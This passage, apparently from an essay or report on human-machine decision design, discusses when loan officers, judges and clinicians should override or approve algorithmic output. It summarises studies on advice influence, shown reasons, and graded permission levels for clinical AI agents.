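An organisation can grant discretion where experts have done well, rather than spreading it evenly. The car-parts retailer could accept its merchants' overrides for new products and ignore them for old ones. The baker's bank could let officers decide on firms with few public records, because lenders with a slider improved on the model only for such customers.

The baker's bank automates the clear cases and sends its officers the uncertain ones, but uncertainty alone is a poor guide to where a person helps. Suppose that 60 of 100 files are clear, and that the software would get 2% of them wrong and an officer 4%. Another 30 are hard for both, with error rates of 20% for the software and 25% for the officer. The last ten involve facts missing from the data, and on those the software's error rate is 30% and the officer's is 15%.

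The software alone would make 10.2 errors on average. Sending her all 40 uncertain files would also result in 10.2 errors, because the extra errors she makes on the 30 hard files would cancel out the ones she avoids on the other ten. Sending her only those ten would reduce the total to 8.7. The bank therefore has to compare her error rate with the software's for each type of file. It also needs a way to get unusual files with confident scores to her, such as giving applicants the right to ask for a review.

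Authority can also depend on an individual's record, since a minority of bail judges consistently did better than the algorithm. But these records are short, so luck can obscure skill. If a loan officer approves 20 applicants the software would reject, and their true default rate is 10%, the bank should expect two defaults, but bad luck alone would produce four or more about 13% of the time. The bank could learn faster by following the software in a few randomly chosen cases where she disagrees with it, as the retailer did with its shops. A court could hardly do the same, because it would have to jail people at random to evaluate a judge.

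### Predictions, recommendations and the expert's own view

Kentucky's judges responded differently to a recommendation than they had to the risk level behind it. A designer who wants experts to weigh the consequences themselves can therefore show only the prediction. This makes sense when the right answer depends on, for example, a patient's own goals. But without a shared cut-off, two loan officers who see the same 12% risk of default may decide differently on a baker's application. If the bank has good reasons for a uniform policy, it should recommend a decision and explain why.

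Software can also comment on the expert's ideas without offering one of its own. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills used cases of children's forearm fractures to compare such a system with one that recommended and defended a single answer. Eleven doctors and ten medical students tried both, and there was no significant difference between doctors and students in how the change of system affected them. The students seemed to cope less well than the doctors when the commenting system was wrong, but a sample of 21 is too small to confirm this.

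Asking for the expert's view first is meant to keep the machine's answer from influencing it. This influence showed up in the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. People who saw each of the model's forecasts before making their own ended up 8 percentiles from the model on average, while those who had to choose between using the model's forecasts and using their own made forecasts 19 percentiles away. In two experiments on judging criminal defendants, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found that wrong AI advice affected people's judgements, particularly if they saw it before judging for themselves (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024).

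Whether this pull is harmful depends on who is more accurate. It improved the student forecasts because the model was more accurate than the participants. In the heart-sound study, answering first brought no overall improvement, even though the AI was failing. A stronger reason to answer first may be that it creates a record. If the loan officer writes "lend" before seeing the score and "refuse" afterwards, the bank knows that the software changed her mind, and over many files it can check whether such changes improve her decisions. Answering first also keeps her in practice, but each file takes longer.

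### Showing uncertainty and reasons

The screen could show when a score is uncertain. Lee and colleagues ran a related experiment in college admissions, though they did not show officers any measure of uncertainty. They built two equally good models for a selective American university, using the same kinds of information but slightly different past data. The models placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

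Showing admissions officers the more favourable of two models' scores didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. The officers were therefore making up their own minds, at least about differences of this kind. But they may have done so by paying little attention to the score, in which case adding a margin of error would hardly matter. The university also used the scores only as a rough guide to which applications deserved an early or closer look, so a bank whose software recommends refusal below a fixed cut-off can't assume its officers would be as independent. The bank could show its officers both scores when two good models disagree, but the admissions study didn't test that either.

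Better evidence comes from a field experiment with loan evaluators, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The lender's algorithm was already highly accurate. Only some evaluators could see the main reasons behind each recommendation. Those who could did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree. They tended to object when the reasons seemed to contradict each other, as they might if the software listed both unstable income and ten years of steady sales for the baker.

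Lu reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. He also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse, which is a reason not to simply tell staff to be sceptical or set them a target for overrides. He gave no effect sizes in the interview, so it is unclear how much a bank would gain.

This result is compatible with Bohlen and colleagues' finding that transparency didn't make people more willing to use a model. Their participants saw general charts of how the model worked before choosing whether to use it, whereas the evaluators saw reasons for a particular recommendation and could check them against a particular file.

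### Approving each action or a class of actions

Software that carries out work needs permissions as well as a good interface. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for clinical systems. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays a patient's potassium results |
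| A1 | Advisory decision support | Suggests a lower dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription for a doctor to confirm |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Changes the dose within set limits without asking each time |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment over months and revises its own plan |

The "action-enablement boundary" between A1 and A2 and the "delegation boundary" between A2 and A3 correspond closely to the action and decision boundaries for software developers. However, A2 requires the doctor's approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so approving an order unread would not qualify. The levels apply to a particular action in a particular task, not to a whole product, so the same system might order a missing blood test at A3 but only advise on chemotherapy.

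Liu and Liu want hospitals to record what each system may do and under what conditions, and to support each permission with evidence from where the system is used. They regard greater autonomy for a system as optional. The scheme is still a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people classify the same system the same way and how the scheme affects care.

Requiring approval for every action can leave an expert little time for each one. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day and a doctor has one hour to check them, which gives her 18 seconds for each. If she instead sets rules in advance that approve classes of routine actions, and these cover 190 of the 200, she has six minutes for each of the other ten. But a mistake in a rule repeats until somebody notices.

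Several recent medical papers roughly agree on when clinicians should stay in control. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* would let an agent monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically, while clinicians confirm or take over riskier steps. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* reserves tasks for doctors when the stakes are high, the output is hard to check, time is critical or the harm may be irreversible. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that oversight matters most just before a consequential or irreversible action, and least as a nominal review at the end. These proposals are based on reasoning, not tests, but they fit Aghion and Tirole's point that a right to step in afterwards is worth little when mistakes are hard to reverse.

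A limit on each action can still allow too much in total. If an agent may raise a dose by 10% without asking, five such steps raise it by 61%. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* therefore proposes that an agent's authority should shrink as fewer options remain for correcting its course, and that people should have to renew it explicitly. If staff approve actions by class, they also need a readable record of what the agent did. One nurse interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* welcomed the idea of a system that coordinated the next steps but still wanted to know what it had done.

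### Where felt control and accuracy conflict

Accuracy and autonomy conflict most clearly when the expert has no more information than the formula. The people with hiring experience predicted best with a fixed formula, but the students in the similar experiments felt the least autonomy with one. In such tasks, letting people adjust the formula's predictions up to a cap largely avoids the conflict, because people value having some control but don't seem to care much about the amount. When the expert has private information, free adjustment can improve both accuracy and satisfaction, and a tight cap would limit these gains.

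In the table, "untested" means that none of the studies described here measured the effect directly.

| Design | Accuracy | Uptake | Felt control | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free adjustment | Better than unaided judgement, worse than a good model unless the expert knows more | Higher | More satisfaction | Untested |
| Capped adjustment | About equal to the model | Higher, even with a small cap | As satisfying as free adjustment | Untested |
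| Weights chosen by experts | Better than unaided judgement, worse than the best formula | Stronger intention to use | Higher | Untested |
| Limited number of overrides | Better than take-it-or-leave-it in one forecasting task | Higher in that task | Untested | Untested |
| Discretion by type of case | Likely gains for new products and little-known customers | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Discretion by individual record | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
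| AI sorts cases by risk | More cancers found in breast screening | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Prediction without recommendation | Untested | Less influence on bail judges | Untested | Untested |
| Expert's view first | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Uncertainty shown | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reasons shown for each case | Better-targeted disagreement in lending | Little change in disagreement | Untested | Untested |
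| Approval by class of action | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The skill column is empty because most of these experiments took less than an hour, and skills fade or grow over months. A bank could collect some of the missing data by having officers decide one clear file in ten before they see the score. The software would still determine the outcome of those files, so the officers' decisions wouldn't affect applicants. The officers would keep assessing applications from ordinary bakeries, and the bank would find out each year whether they could still do so without help.
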